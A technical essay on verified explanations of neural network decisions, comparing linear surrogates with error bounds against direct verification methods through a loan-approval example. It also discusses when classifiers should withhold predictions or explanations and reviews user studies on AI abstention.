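In this example, the surrogate is the tangent at $x_0 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.3)$, and the rejection band runs from 0 to 0.3. The band comes from the error bound for a box of half-width 0.15, but every feature can vary over its whole range from 0 to 1, as in Fernandes and Rocha's experiments. With nothing fixed, the surrogate's lowest score is −1.45. Fixing $x_1$ raises this minimum by 1.2 and fixing $x_3$ raises it by 0.7, which brings it to 0.45, above the band. No single feature or other pair is enough, so the minimum-size explanation is $\{x_1, x_3\}$. With these two features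 fixed, the surrogate classifies the input as positive whatever value $x_2$ takes.

At $x_2 = 1$ the surrogate's score is 1.45 and the network's is −0.35. Past the bend, raising $x_2$ lowers the network's score, and when $x_2$ is above 0.825 the network's output is a refusal. For an applicant with the same $x_1$ and $x_3$ and an $x_2$ of 0.9, the output would be a refusal despite the proof of approval from the surrogate.

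Over the full range, the network's decision has no explanation shorter than the complete list of features. The pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ fails only when $x_3$ is above 0.95, but it isn't the explanation that the surrogate's proof gives.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) says in its review of earlier work that researchers have computed formal explanations of complex models from surrogates, but that the guarantee does not necessarily hold for the original model. Boumazouza was the lead author of both papers it cites as examples.

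### Keeping the proof inside the box

The proof failed because it covered inputs that the error bound did not. If the features vary only inside the box $B$ where the bound holds, a proof of a positive answer carries over to the network:

1. The bank sets the upper threshold at $t_+ = -a$, where $a$ is the proved lower limit on $f - g$ in $B$.
2. The bank finds a set of features $S$ such that $g(x) > -a$ for every $x$ in $B$ that matches the applicant on $S$.
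3. For each of those inputs, $f(x) \ge g(x) + a > 0$, so the network's answer is positive too.

The same argument works for negative answers, with the upper limit on $f - g$ in place of the lower one. The last step needs no computation, so once the bank has the error bound, every proof about the surrogate's answers inside the box also holds for the network's.

At a half-width of 0.15, $a$ is −0.3 and the surrogate's explanation is $\{x_1\}$, with a worst-case score of 0.35. The network's score is therefore at least 0.05 for every neighbour in the box who shares the applicant's $x_1$. (It is really at least 0.35, because none of them reaches the bend.)

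The explanation has to include the box. "Your $x_1$ of 0.6 guarantees approval" is false as it stands, but true if we add the condition that $x_2$ stays between 0.05 and 0.35 and $x_3$ between 0.15 and 0.45. A bank that omits this condition to shorten the letter is relying on the failed proof again.

The shortest explanation of the surrogate's answer may not be the shortest for the network's. The proof about the surrogate has to allow for the worst error anywhere in the box, so the explanation can include features that the network's decision doesn't depend on there. The table compares the shortest explanations of the two answers for the same applicant and boxes.

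| Half-width $r$ | Surrogate with error bound | Network itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no features | no features |
| 0.15 | $x_1$ | no features |
| 0.175 | $x_1$ with $x_2$ or $x_3$ | any one feature |
| 0.2 | all three | any one feature |

At 0.2 the bank would tell the applicant that all her details mattered, when any one of them would have secured the approval.

An analyst could recover some of this by computing the error bound only over the neighbours who share the fixed values. At a half-width of 0.2, no neighbour with an $x_1$ of 0.6 crosses the bend. The tangent is exact for them, so the threshold drops to 0 and $x_1$ alone is enough. But the verifier has to run again for each set of features the analyst wants to try, and it could have checked the network's decision directly in that time.

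### Rejections do not carry over

At a half-width of 0.3, the surrogate declines to classify inputs with scores from 0 to 1.2. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ keeps its score between 0.35 and 0.95, which is a valid proof of rejection. Every neighbour this proof covers has $x_1 + x_2 = 0.8$, which is short of the bend, so the surrogate matches the network exactly. The network gives these neighbours the same scores but approves them all.

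So the two features that "explain" the rejection pick out a group of people about whom the surrogate is never wrong. The surrogate rejects them because its error is 1.2 in a distant corner of the box, where $x_1$ is 0.9 and $x_2$ is 0.5. The rejection doesn't mean that the surrogate can't approximate the network for these people. Nor does it mean that the network is uncertain about them, unless the bank counts a score of 0.35 as uncertain.

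The error bound shows why, since it puts the network's score between $g + a$ and $g + b$, where $b$ is the upper limit on $f - g$. For a positive answer, that whole range is above zero. A rejection means the range includes zero, so the bound doesn't determine the network's class. In this box $a$ is −1.2 and $b$ is 0, so with a surrogate score of 0.65, the applicant's network score could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.65. The proof establishes that the bank's rule declines, and that rule depends on the verifier's bound as well as on the two models.

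The bound also cannot show that the surrogate is wrong about a particular person, because it only limits how large the error can be. To show that, the bank would need a proof that the error is at least a certain size.

One kind of rejection by the surrogate also holds for the network. If the surrogate's score is between $-m - a$ and $m - b$, the network's score is within the margin $m$ of zero. A set of fixed features that keeps the surrogate's score in this zone also keeps the network's score within the margin. But the zone shrinks as the error bound grows, while the ordinary rejection band widens. A poor surrogate therefore makes these informative proofs longer and shortens the uninformative proofs of ordinary rejection. With $m = 0.2$ and an error bound of half-width 0.15, the zone runs from 0.1 to 0.2. Any single free feature can move the surrogate's score by at least 0.3, so the proof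 must fix every feature. It then applies to only one person, and running the network on that person's data would be simpler.

### A guarantee for most neighbours

Koriche and colleagues connect the surrogate to the network in a weaker way, which allows exceptions and limits how common they are. Their features are yes-or-no, coded as +1 and −1. The surrogate is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ with at most $k$ nonzero weights, and it must equal the network's output at $x_0$. The relevance error is

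$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(f(z) - f(x_0)\big)^2 \;\Big|\; w\cdot z = w\cdot x_0\Big]$$

The condition after the bar restricts the average to inputs that the surrogate does not distinguish from $x_0$. If the network outputs only +1 and −1, the squared term is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree, so the relevance error is the share of these inputs that get the opposite decision from $x_0$.

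We can score the failed proof at the start in a similar way. If $x_2$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, then 17.5% of people with the applicant's $x_1$ and $x_3$ get a refusal.

Koriche and colleagues use an imagined approved applicant to show how allowing exceptions can shorten an explanation. A strict explanation of her approval might need six conditions: the age of her account, her citizenship, her income, her debts, her credit history and her time in work. A shorter one could use only income and debts. If 2% of the applicants who meet those two conditions get a different decision, most people would probably still prefer the shorter explanation.

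A weighted sum also covers people whom a list of features would leave out. Suppose the first two features have equal weights and the applicant has +1 for one and −1 for the other. Someone with these two values swapped differs from the applicant on both features but has the same total, so the surrogate cannot distinguish the two people. The relevance error includes this person too.

Computing the best explanation exactly is infeasible for networks of any substantial size. The analyst has to choose $k$ features out of many and, for each choice, count decisions over a number of inputs that doubles with every free feature. Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the best explanation of a ReLU network is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that combines a search for a solution with a count to check it. The counting is hard even when the network's weights are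 known.

They therefore minimize the fidelity error instead, which removes the condition and compares the surrogate with the network over all the sampled inputs:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(w\cdot z - f(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

An analyst can estimate this by running both models on a sample. It limits the relevance error for the following reason:

1. The surrogate matches the network at $x_0$, so for every look-alike $z$ the surrogate's output is $f(x_0)$.
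2. The gap between surrogate and network at $z$ is then the same as the gap between the network's outputs at $x_0$ and at $z$. The relevance error is therefore the average fidelity error among the look-alikes.
3. The look-alikes can't contribute more error than the whole sample does, so their average is at most $F(w)$ divided by the probability of being a look-alike.
4. The sampling keeps each of the applicant's values with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\sigma})$, where a larger $\sigma$ keeps the samples closer to her. Anyone who matches her on all $k$ features is a look-alike, so that probability is at least $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$.

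The result is $R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k F(w)$. With five features and $\sigma = 2$, the factor is 1.9, so if the fidelity error were 0.02, at most 3.8% of look-alikes would get the other decision.

LIME's surrogates usually fail the first step because they don't match the network at $x_0$. In the experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the methods of Koriche and colleagues, but theirs consistently had a lower relevance error. An analyst who chose the surrogate with the lowest fidelity error would therefore sometimes have chosen the worse explanation. A surrogate can also have a high fidelity error but a low relevance error, because it is right about the look-alikes and wrong about other inputs. The bound is of little use in that case.

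The theory requires very large samples. For five features out of 100, estimating the fidelity error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 2.9 million runs of the network. Koriche and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, which is plausible, but with fewer runs the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

For numeric features, the third step divides by zero, because almost nobody has an $x_1$ of exactly 0.6 and the probability of a match is therefore zero. The bound is then infinite, so the surrogate could contradict the network for any share of the neighbours who match the applicant exactly. Using a range instead of an exact value avoids this. Suppose the bank has set its thresholds from a conformal sample, so that the surrogate contradicts the network for at most 5% of neighbours. Neighbours with an $x_1$ of at least 0.6 make up half the box, so the surrogate contradicts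 the network for at most 10% of them.

### Explaining the network without a surrogate

If the bank has the network's weights, it can skip the surrogate. The deletion algorithm works on any model, but a network needs a verifier in place of the linear programming solver. The verifier has to solve one problem for every feature, and each problem is NP-hard. Several recent papers have made this direct approach faster.

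Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, run a crude check before calling the exact solver. They pass ranges through the network layer by layer and compare the output ranges. In their small example, the winning class scores 1.4 and the other class 0.4. When the second feature is free to vary, the winning class's score stays between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so the feature can be dropped without running the solver. When the first feature is free instead, the ranges are 0.2 to 1.0 and −0.3 to 0.5. These overlap, so the solver has to run, but it can use the narrower ranges to simplify its constraints.

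On MNIST handwritten digits and a network with six layers of eight neurons, this cut the time per image from about 460 seconds to 126. The largest saving, 89%, was on a smaller set of digit images. On the simplest networks, the extra check often took more time than it saved. For the sonar data and a network with three layers of four neurons, the time per case doubled, though only to 0.6 seconds.

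Gomes and colleagues work at the same institute as Fernandes and Rocha, and their explanations hold over the full range of every feature, not just in a small box. But their networks are tiny, with a few dozen neurons. The timings are also odd. For the 20 MNIST images, total solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, while the whole procedure still took 2,513. Either nearly all the remaining time goes on propagating ranges and rewriting constraints, which better code could reduce, or 0.13 seconds isn't the full total. It does seem too short for a solver that has to check every pixel in an explanation.

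*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the direct method closest to using a surrogate. The method merges neurons that behave alike to make a smaller network, and tracks the error this introduces, so the smaller network returns a range that always contains the original's output. If some features guarantee the decision across that whole range, they also guarantee it for the original network. The same argument applies to the surrogate and its error bound.

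A set of features can also be sufficient for the original network but not for the merged one. In one of the paper's examples, fixing a single feature is enough for the original network, but in the merged network the two classes' ranges overlap (4 to 28 and 17 to 59). When this happens, the algorithm looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the decision changes, the feature it tried to drop has to stay in the explanation. If not, the merging was too coarse, so the algorithm splits some neurons and tries again. The final explanation is subset-minimal for the original network, which a linear surrogate with a fixed error bound can't guarantee.

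The average time fell from 208 seconds to 122 for an MNIST image, and from six and a half hours to under three for a traffic sign. Bassan and colleagues also checked Anchors' explanations for the same images. Anchors took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations for digits guaranteed the network's decision. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, only 3% did.

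*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) works with the largest networks. Its program, FaVeX, tests groups of features together when it can and single features when it can't. It also reuses work between questions, since each question differs from the last by only about one feature. When it looks for an input that changes the decision, it starts from the most promising input of the previous search and varies only the new feature. The table gives its results on MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels.

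| Network | ReLU units | Half-width | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The verifier often ran out of time on the two convolutional networks, so De Palma and colleagues changed the definition of an explanation. They sort pixels into three groups: those that provably don't matter, those for which the verifier found an input that changes the decision, and those it couldn't settle within 60 seconds. On the largest network, 207 of the 457 pixels were in the second group and 249 in the third. Under the usual definition, explaining an image took four hours on the same network, and the verifier found no decision-changing inputs.

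The unsettled pixels resemble a surrogate's rejections, since both can result from a verifier's limits rather than from anything in the network, but De Palma and colleagues label these pixels separately. They also acknowledge that the two convolutional networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, and that even the larger one is small compared with those in many real applications.

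### Two routes through the same verifier

Proofs about the surrogate are easy, but they hold for the network only if the bank has an error bound, and proving that bound requires a verifier. The surrogate still helps because the verifier might have to run only once per box instead of once per feature.

Linear relaxation has the same advantage without a surrogate, because its lower linear function can stand in for the network when the bank wants to explain an approval. Boumazouza and colleagues use it this way to free several features at once. Testing features separately isn't enough for this, because two features can each be harmless alone but change the decision together. In a linear function, the effects add up, so their method calculates how much freeing each feature could reduce the network's margin and frees as many as the margin allows. With two classes, sorting the features by this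 amount gives the best choice. With more classes, each rival class sets its own limit. This is a knapsack problem like the one for rejections, and they solve it with a quick approximate method. In a single round, this method was about ten times as fast as an exact solver and left at most about nine extra features in the explanation.

For an approval, this can't give a longer explanation than a surrogate whose error bound comes from the same relaxation. If $L$ is the lower function, the bound $a$ is the smallest value of $L - g$ in the box, so $L \ge g + a$ everywhere in it. Any features that keep $g + a$ above zero therefore also keep $L$ above zero. In the three-feature example at a half-width of 0.2, the lower function is $1.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 - x_3 - 0.15$, and its worst score in the box is −0.15. Fixing $x_1$ adds 0.25, which makes the worst score positive, whereas the surrogate needed all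 three features. At 0.15, the lower function is positive throughout the box, which proves that the network approves every neighbour, while the surrogate still had to fix $x_1$.

When a box is too large, the relaxation is loose and the method can't free anything, just as a loose error bound makes the surrogate decline. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this by first letting only a few features vary at a time, without specifying which, and then recalculating the bounds after each batch they free. In the example, no single feature can cross the bend at a half-width of 0.2, so the bounds are exact if only one varies.

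They compared the method with VeriX+, an earlier program that uses an exact verifier, on four networks for digits and traffic signs. On the convolutional network for digits, their explanations averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor, while those from VeriX+ averaged 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. On one traffic-sign network their explanations were larger than those from VeriX+, at 333 features against 313, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. A single round of the method had reached 243 features on that network. Later rounds should only shorten the list, but they seem to have lengthened it, though perhaps the averages cover different images. The boxes were small, with half-widths of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

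If a single pass isn't tight enough, the bank needs a verifier that splits the problem into cases, and the surrogate may then be harder to prove things about than the network. The surrogate's error bound has to hold while every feature varies at once, whereas a direct method fixes the features in the explanation and only has to show that the network's score stays on one side of zero. On the largest network in the table, under the usual definition, the direct method ended with an average of 452 of the 784 pixels fixed, and the verifier had run out of time on every one of them. There is little reason to expect a tight error bound for a surrogate of that network over the same box.

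The surrogate still has some advantages. It gives the applicant one set of weights, while linear relaxation gives two functions with different weights and an abductive explanation gives no weights. After one successful run of the verifier, the bank can also explain the surrogate's answer for any neighbour in the box with a little arithmetic, whereas the deletion algorithm must be rerun for each person. The two functions from the relaxation can be reused in the same way. If the bank buys its scores from a company that won't disclose the network, it can still fit a surrogate, but it can't prove an error bound and can only get a guarantee about most neighbours.

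No direct method for general networks finds a minimum-size explanation as quickly as sorting does for a linear model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* notes that for an ordinary network, the number of verifier runs can grow exponentially with the number of features, which is infeasible even for toy examples. The paper instead uses a network that passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. The analyst can then rank the features by how far each one could lower the score, and the number of further runs needed to find the shortest explanation grows only logarithmically with the number of features. A bank that is still choosing its model could use this kind of network and would need no surrogate. But such a network can't learn that a high income is suspicious only after a short time in a job, because it scores each feature separately.

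## What a refusal tells the person who receives it

When the surrogate abstains, the network has still scored the applicant. The bank has to decide what to do with that score and what to tell her.

### Withholding the decision, the reasons or neither

The bank could withhold the prediction and have a loan officer decide the application instead of the network. It could withhold only the explanation, so the applicant learns whether she got the loan but not why. Or it could give her both the decision and the surrogate's weights, with a warning that the weights may be unreliable.

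If the network approves a loan applicant, withholding the prediction delays her loan, and the officer who reviews her application may turn her down. Withholding only the explanation does her little harm. If the network denies her the loan, review by an officer gives her another chance, while a denial without reasons gives her nothing to correct or contest. A warning that the explanation's weights may be inaccurate helps her only if it is specific enough to show which weights to doubt, such as a warning that they may be wrong for people with a high income and a new job.

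*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a similar choice for a spam filter. When the filter's classification of a message is uncertain, it could pass the message to the company's security staff or deliver it with a warning.

Fernandes and Rocha leave open whether a rejection withholds only the explanation or also the decision. In their introduction, they present rejection as an alternative to "forcing potentially misleading explanations", which suggests that the bank would keep the decision and drop the explanation. But in their conclusion, they want rigorous reasons why "a decision should be rejected", which suggests that a person would make the decision instead.

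The better choice depends on why the surrogate declined. If the network's score is near zero, the decision is in doubt, and an officer should probably look at it. If the surrogate declined only because the error bound is too large, as it is for $x_0$ in the three-feature example with a half-width of 0.25, the decision is not in doubt. Withholding a clear approval would then penalize the applicant for how the network scores other people.

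### What triggers a refusal and what the user learns

Artelt and colleagues start with a system that already refuses some inputs. In their experiments, it refuses when no class fits the input well compared with a set of earlier labelled cases. To explain one refusal, they use a method much like LIME:

1. Sample inputs around the refused one.
2. Record which of them the system also refuses.
3. Fit a simple model, here a decision tree, that predicts the refusals.
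4. Tell the user which features matter most in the tree, or give a counterfactual, a small change to the input after which the tree would no longer predict a refusal.

The method works for any system whose refusals can be observed, but the tree may not match the system. Artelt and colleagues tested three types of classifier on one wine dataset and three medical ones. The share of refused inputs for which the tree also predicted a refusal ranged from 31% to 100%. The lowest share was for a nearest-neighbour classifier on records of patients with possible liver fibrosis. The tree predicted that this classifier would answer for most of the records it refused, so the tree could hardly explain those refusals.

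Artelt and colleagues also added noise to a random 30% of the features and looked at inputs that the system refused only because of the noise. A good explanation should name the noisy features. The importance scores recovered between 18% and 58% of them, depending on the dataset and classifier, and the counterfactuals recovered between 4% and 50%. They attribute this partly to brevity, since an explanation with few features must miss some of the noisy ones.

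The higher figures are puzzling, though, because the counterfactuals are so short. The prenatal screening data has 18 features, so about five were noisy. With a random forest, the counterfactuals in the first test changed 1.2 features on average. At that rate they could identify at most a quarter of the noisy features, but the reported recovery is 50%. Either the counterfactuals changed many more features in the noise test, or the figure measures something other than the share of noisy features recovered.

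A refusal rule designed to be understandable needs no second model to explain it. *L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2024) builds such a rule from counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that the classifier would put in a different class. The program searches for counterfactuals and measures the distance to the nearest one. If that distance is below a threshold, the program declines and produces a short text about that counterfactual.

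On a German credit dataset, this raised accuracy from 73.5% to 80.3% on the cases the program still answered, but it declined 34% of them all. The threshold was a distance of 3,717, which suggests that the program measured the features in their raw units. If so, loan size would outweigh features such as age, and a "close" counterfactual would mostly mean one with a similar loan amount. The results come from 200 test cases per dataset, and Punzi and colleagues call them preliminary.

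For a linear surrogate, the distance rule is already familiar. If we ignore the limits on the features, the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with the opposite sign is

$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. Declining below a fixed distance is therefore the same as declining in a band centred on a score of zero. So a surrogate with a symmetric band could offer counterfactuals without changing its rule.

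The made-up loan surrogate from the beginning declined to answer for an applicant with a debt of 0.4, because her score of 0.2 was below the upper threshold of 0.4. If each of the three features can vary from 0 to 1, a proof of this refusal has to list all three, but a counterfactual can mention debt alone. Debt has a weight of −4, so the surrogate would have answered "approve" if her debt had been below 0.35, which is something she can act on. But if the network has already denied her the loan and the bank is withholding only the explanation, paying off some debt might get her the explanation but not the loan.

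REX, the rejector in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, uses an explanation's feature weights and measures of its faithfulness and stability to predict whether the explanation is good. If the predicted quality is too low, the user receives neither the model's prediction nor the explanation, and is given no reason for the refusal.

All three methods withhold the prediction. None is designed for a bank that wants to announce the network's decision but withhold the explanation when it is unreliable.

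### How well a rejector can recognize poor explanations

Stradiotti and colleagues trained REX on explanations already labeled good or bad. For five public datasets, they simulated the labels. An explanation counted as good if it was not in the worst 10% for either faithfulness or stability, and if its weights were plausible. They judged plausibility using lists of features that should or shouldn't matter, based on clinical guidelines for the medical data and on fairness or likely spurious correlations for the rest.

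Stradiotti and colleagues also collected real ratings of explanations for a model that estimates the chance that a football shot becomes a goal. They trained the model on 21,337 shots from four European leagues and explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from the Italian league. Each rater saw the players' positions, the predicted chance, and arrows showing which features raised or lowered it. The 175 participants each rated 30 explanations on a five-point scale, so every explanation received five ratings. The researchers kept the ratings of the 149 people who passed their checks and dropped explanations on which the raters disagreed too much. They counted an explanation as bad if its average rating was below 3.

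The table shows how well REX and four other rejectors separated good explanations from bad ones. Each score is the probability that a rejector ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis for rejecting | Breast cancer surgery (simulated) | Sleep stages (simulated) | Census income (simulated) | Football (real ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
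| REX | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Low confidence in the prediction | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Unusual input | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Unusual explanation | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Earlier model of human preferences | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

On the other two simulated datasets, REX scored 0.90 and 0.99. These scores are less impressive than they look because Stradiotti and colleagues computed the labels from the same weights and measures that REX receives as input, so REX only had to recover their formula. The football ratings are a more realistic test, and on them REX did better than its competitors but was still often wrong.

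The result for sleep stages is a problem for any rule that declines when confidence is low. A score of 0.24 is far below chance, so the most confident predictions tended to have the worst explanations. Reversing the ranking would have scored 0.76, almost as much as REX. A rejection band around a score of zero would have removed many of the better explanations and kept the worse ones.

### Should a poor explanation block a good prediction?

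Stradiotti and colleagues argue that a model should withhold a prediction when its explanation is poor. A poor explanation can persuade someone to accept a wrong prediction, and some laws require predictions to be explained. They also point out that a model can be accurate and confident while relying on the wrong features, which an explanation might reveal but the model's confidence would not.

The argument against withholding predictions is that good ones are lost. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that REX does not try to improve predictive performance. If the quality of an explanation has little to do with whether the prediction is right, the withheld predictions will be about as accurate as the others, and the people who decide instead may do worse. The case for withholding is even weaker when the explanation is a linear surrogate. The surrogate may be poor only because the network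 is nonlinear near the applicant, and the bank may be able to explain the same decision another way, such as with a direct proof about the network.

The football raters said how much they agreed with each explanation, so an explanation rated "poor" may still be faithful to the network. For example, if the bank's network refuses people from one part of town, a reviewer might well mark a faithful explanation as bad. REX would then withhold both the explanation and the decision, which would protect the applicant. If the bank used the same rejector to withhold only the explanation, it would enforce a discriminatory decision and hide the evidence that it was discriminatory.

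This is a reason for the proposal to separate the two cases. If the surrogate can't approximate the network, the bank has a good reason to withhold the surrogate's weights and look for another explanation, but not to discard the decision. If the network's own prediction is uncertain, or a faithful explanation shows that it relies on something improper, the decision needs human review.

### Does a refusal need its own reason?

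In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, the philosopher Daniela Schuster (2024) starts from the principle that AI systems should give evidence or reasons for all their outputs, which, taken literally, includes refusals. Reasons for a refusal can also show which details to check or what kind of training data is missing. But she allows that people sometimes need no explanation, because abstaining is a cautious fallback that doesn't push them towards either answer. They would still become skeptical of a system that abstained too often.

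The exception makes sense when the bank withholds the prediction, because a loan officer will then make the decision and can give reasons for it. It doesn't make sense when the bank tells the applicant she has been refused and withholds only the explanation. The refusal is no less serious for her because the surrogate gave no explanation, and she has at least as strong a claim to a reason as applicants who received one.

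Schuster also argues that how a system comes to abstain limits the reasons it can give. Some systems learn to abstain during training, as one more possible output. In one experiment she describes, researchers scrambled the labels of all the monkey pictures in an image classifier's training data. The classifier learned to abstain on monkeys, and a heat map showed that it was responding to typical monkey features. Other systems abstain when their certainty falls below a threshold added after training. Schuster holds that the only direct reason such a system can give is that its certainty was too low.

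A linear surrogate with two thresholds is one of the systems with an added threshold, but her conclusion is too strong for it. Fernandes and Rocha's proofs identify particular features that keep the score inside the band, and the trees of Artelt and colleagues can identify features under any refusal rule. Her conclusion does apply to the thresholds themselves, because a list of the applicant's details can't explain a band whose width comes from an error bound.

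Another of her distinctions would help a bank word its letter. Someone can suspend judgment because they have a positive reason to, or merely because they lack enough reason to believe either answer. In machine learning, she connects the first with inputs unlike the training data and the second with ambiguous inputs. A bank using a surrogate has a positive reason to suspend judgment when an applicant falls outside the trust region, because it has no guarantee there. A score inside the band means only that the bound doesn't determine the class, so a letter telling that applicant the case is unusual would be false.

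### How people respond to refusals

As of early December 2026, no published user study appears to compare refusals that give a case-specific reason with refusals that don't. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) considers the related question of whether explanations help people check claims about non-disclosure agreements, including when a model refers only some of the cases to them. Other studies have tested how people respond to refusals without reasons.

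Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. An AI system had deferred to a human on all 80 photographs. For each photograph, participants learned that the system had deferred, what it predicted, both, or neither. They did best when they knew about the deferral but not the prediction.

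This result favors withholding a doubtful prediction over giving it with a warning. However, Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the system was wrong on half of them, which made its predictions worthless as advice. A network's decision can be far more reliable than that even when the surrogate declines, so the result doesn't show that a bank should withhold the decision.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how refusals affect trust in later advice. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. For one group, the AI adviser replied "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. These participants knew that the adviser gave advice only when it judged its input useful, but they got no reason for the individual refusals.

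Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, 53% of those in the group that received refusals switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, compared with 38% in a group that always received advice. Among the others, the shares were 68% and 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that refusals spare confident users the effort of weighing every recommendation against their own judgment. But on two decisions, the AI in the comparison group recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. This needless disagreement may have made confident users less receptive, and the refusals may have helped only by avoiding it.

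The most worrying evidence comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI model scored three possible causes. Half the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead, nearly all of which were wrong.

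For conditions with misleading scores, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the scores, and 55% when the model deferred, so withholding the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy. But they failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases when the model deferred, compared with 31% without AI. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the increase, although the rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed.

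Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. A loan officer could likewise take a refusal as a bad sign about the applicant, when the only problem is that a linear model doesn't fit the network near her application. A sentence giving that reason might prevent the mistake, but the user studies haven't compared refusals with and without one.
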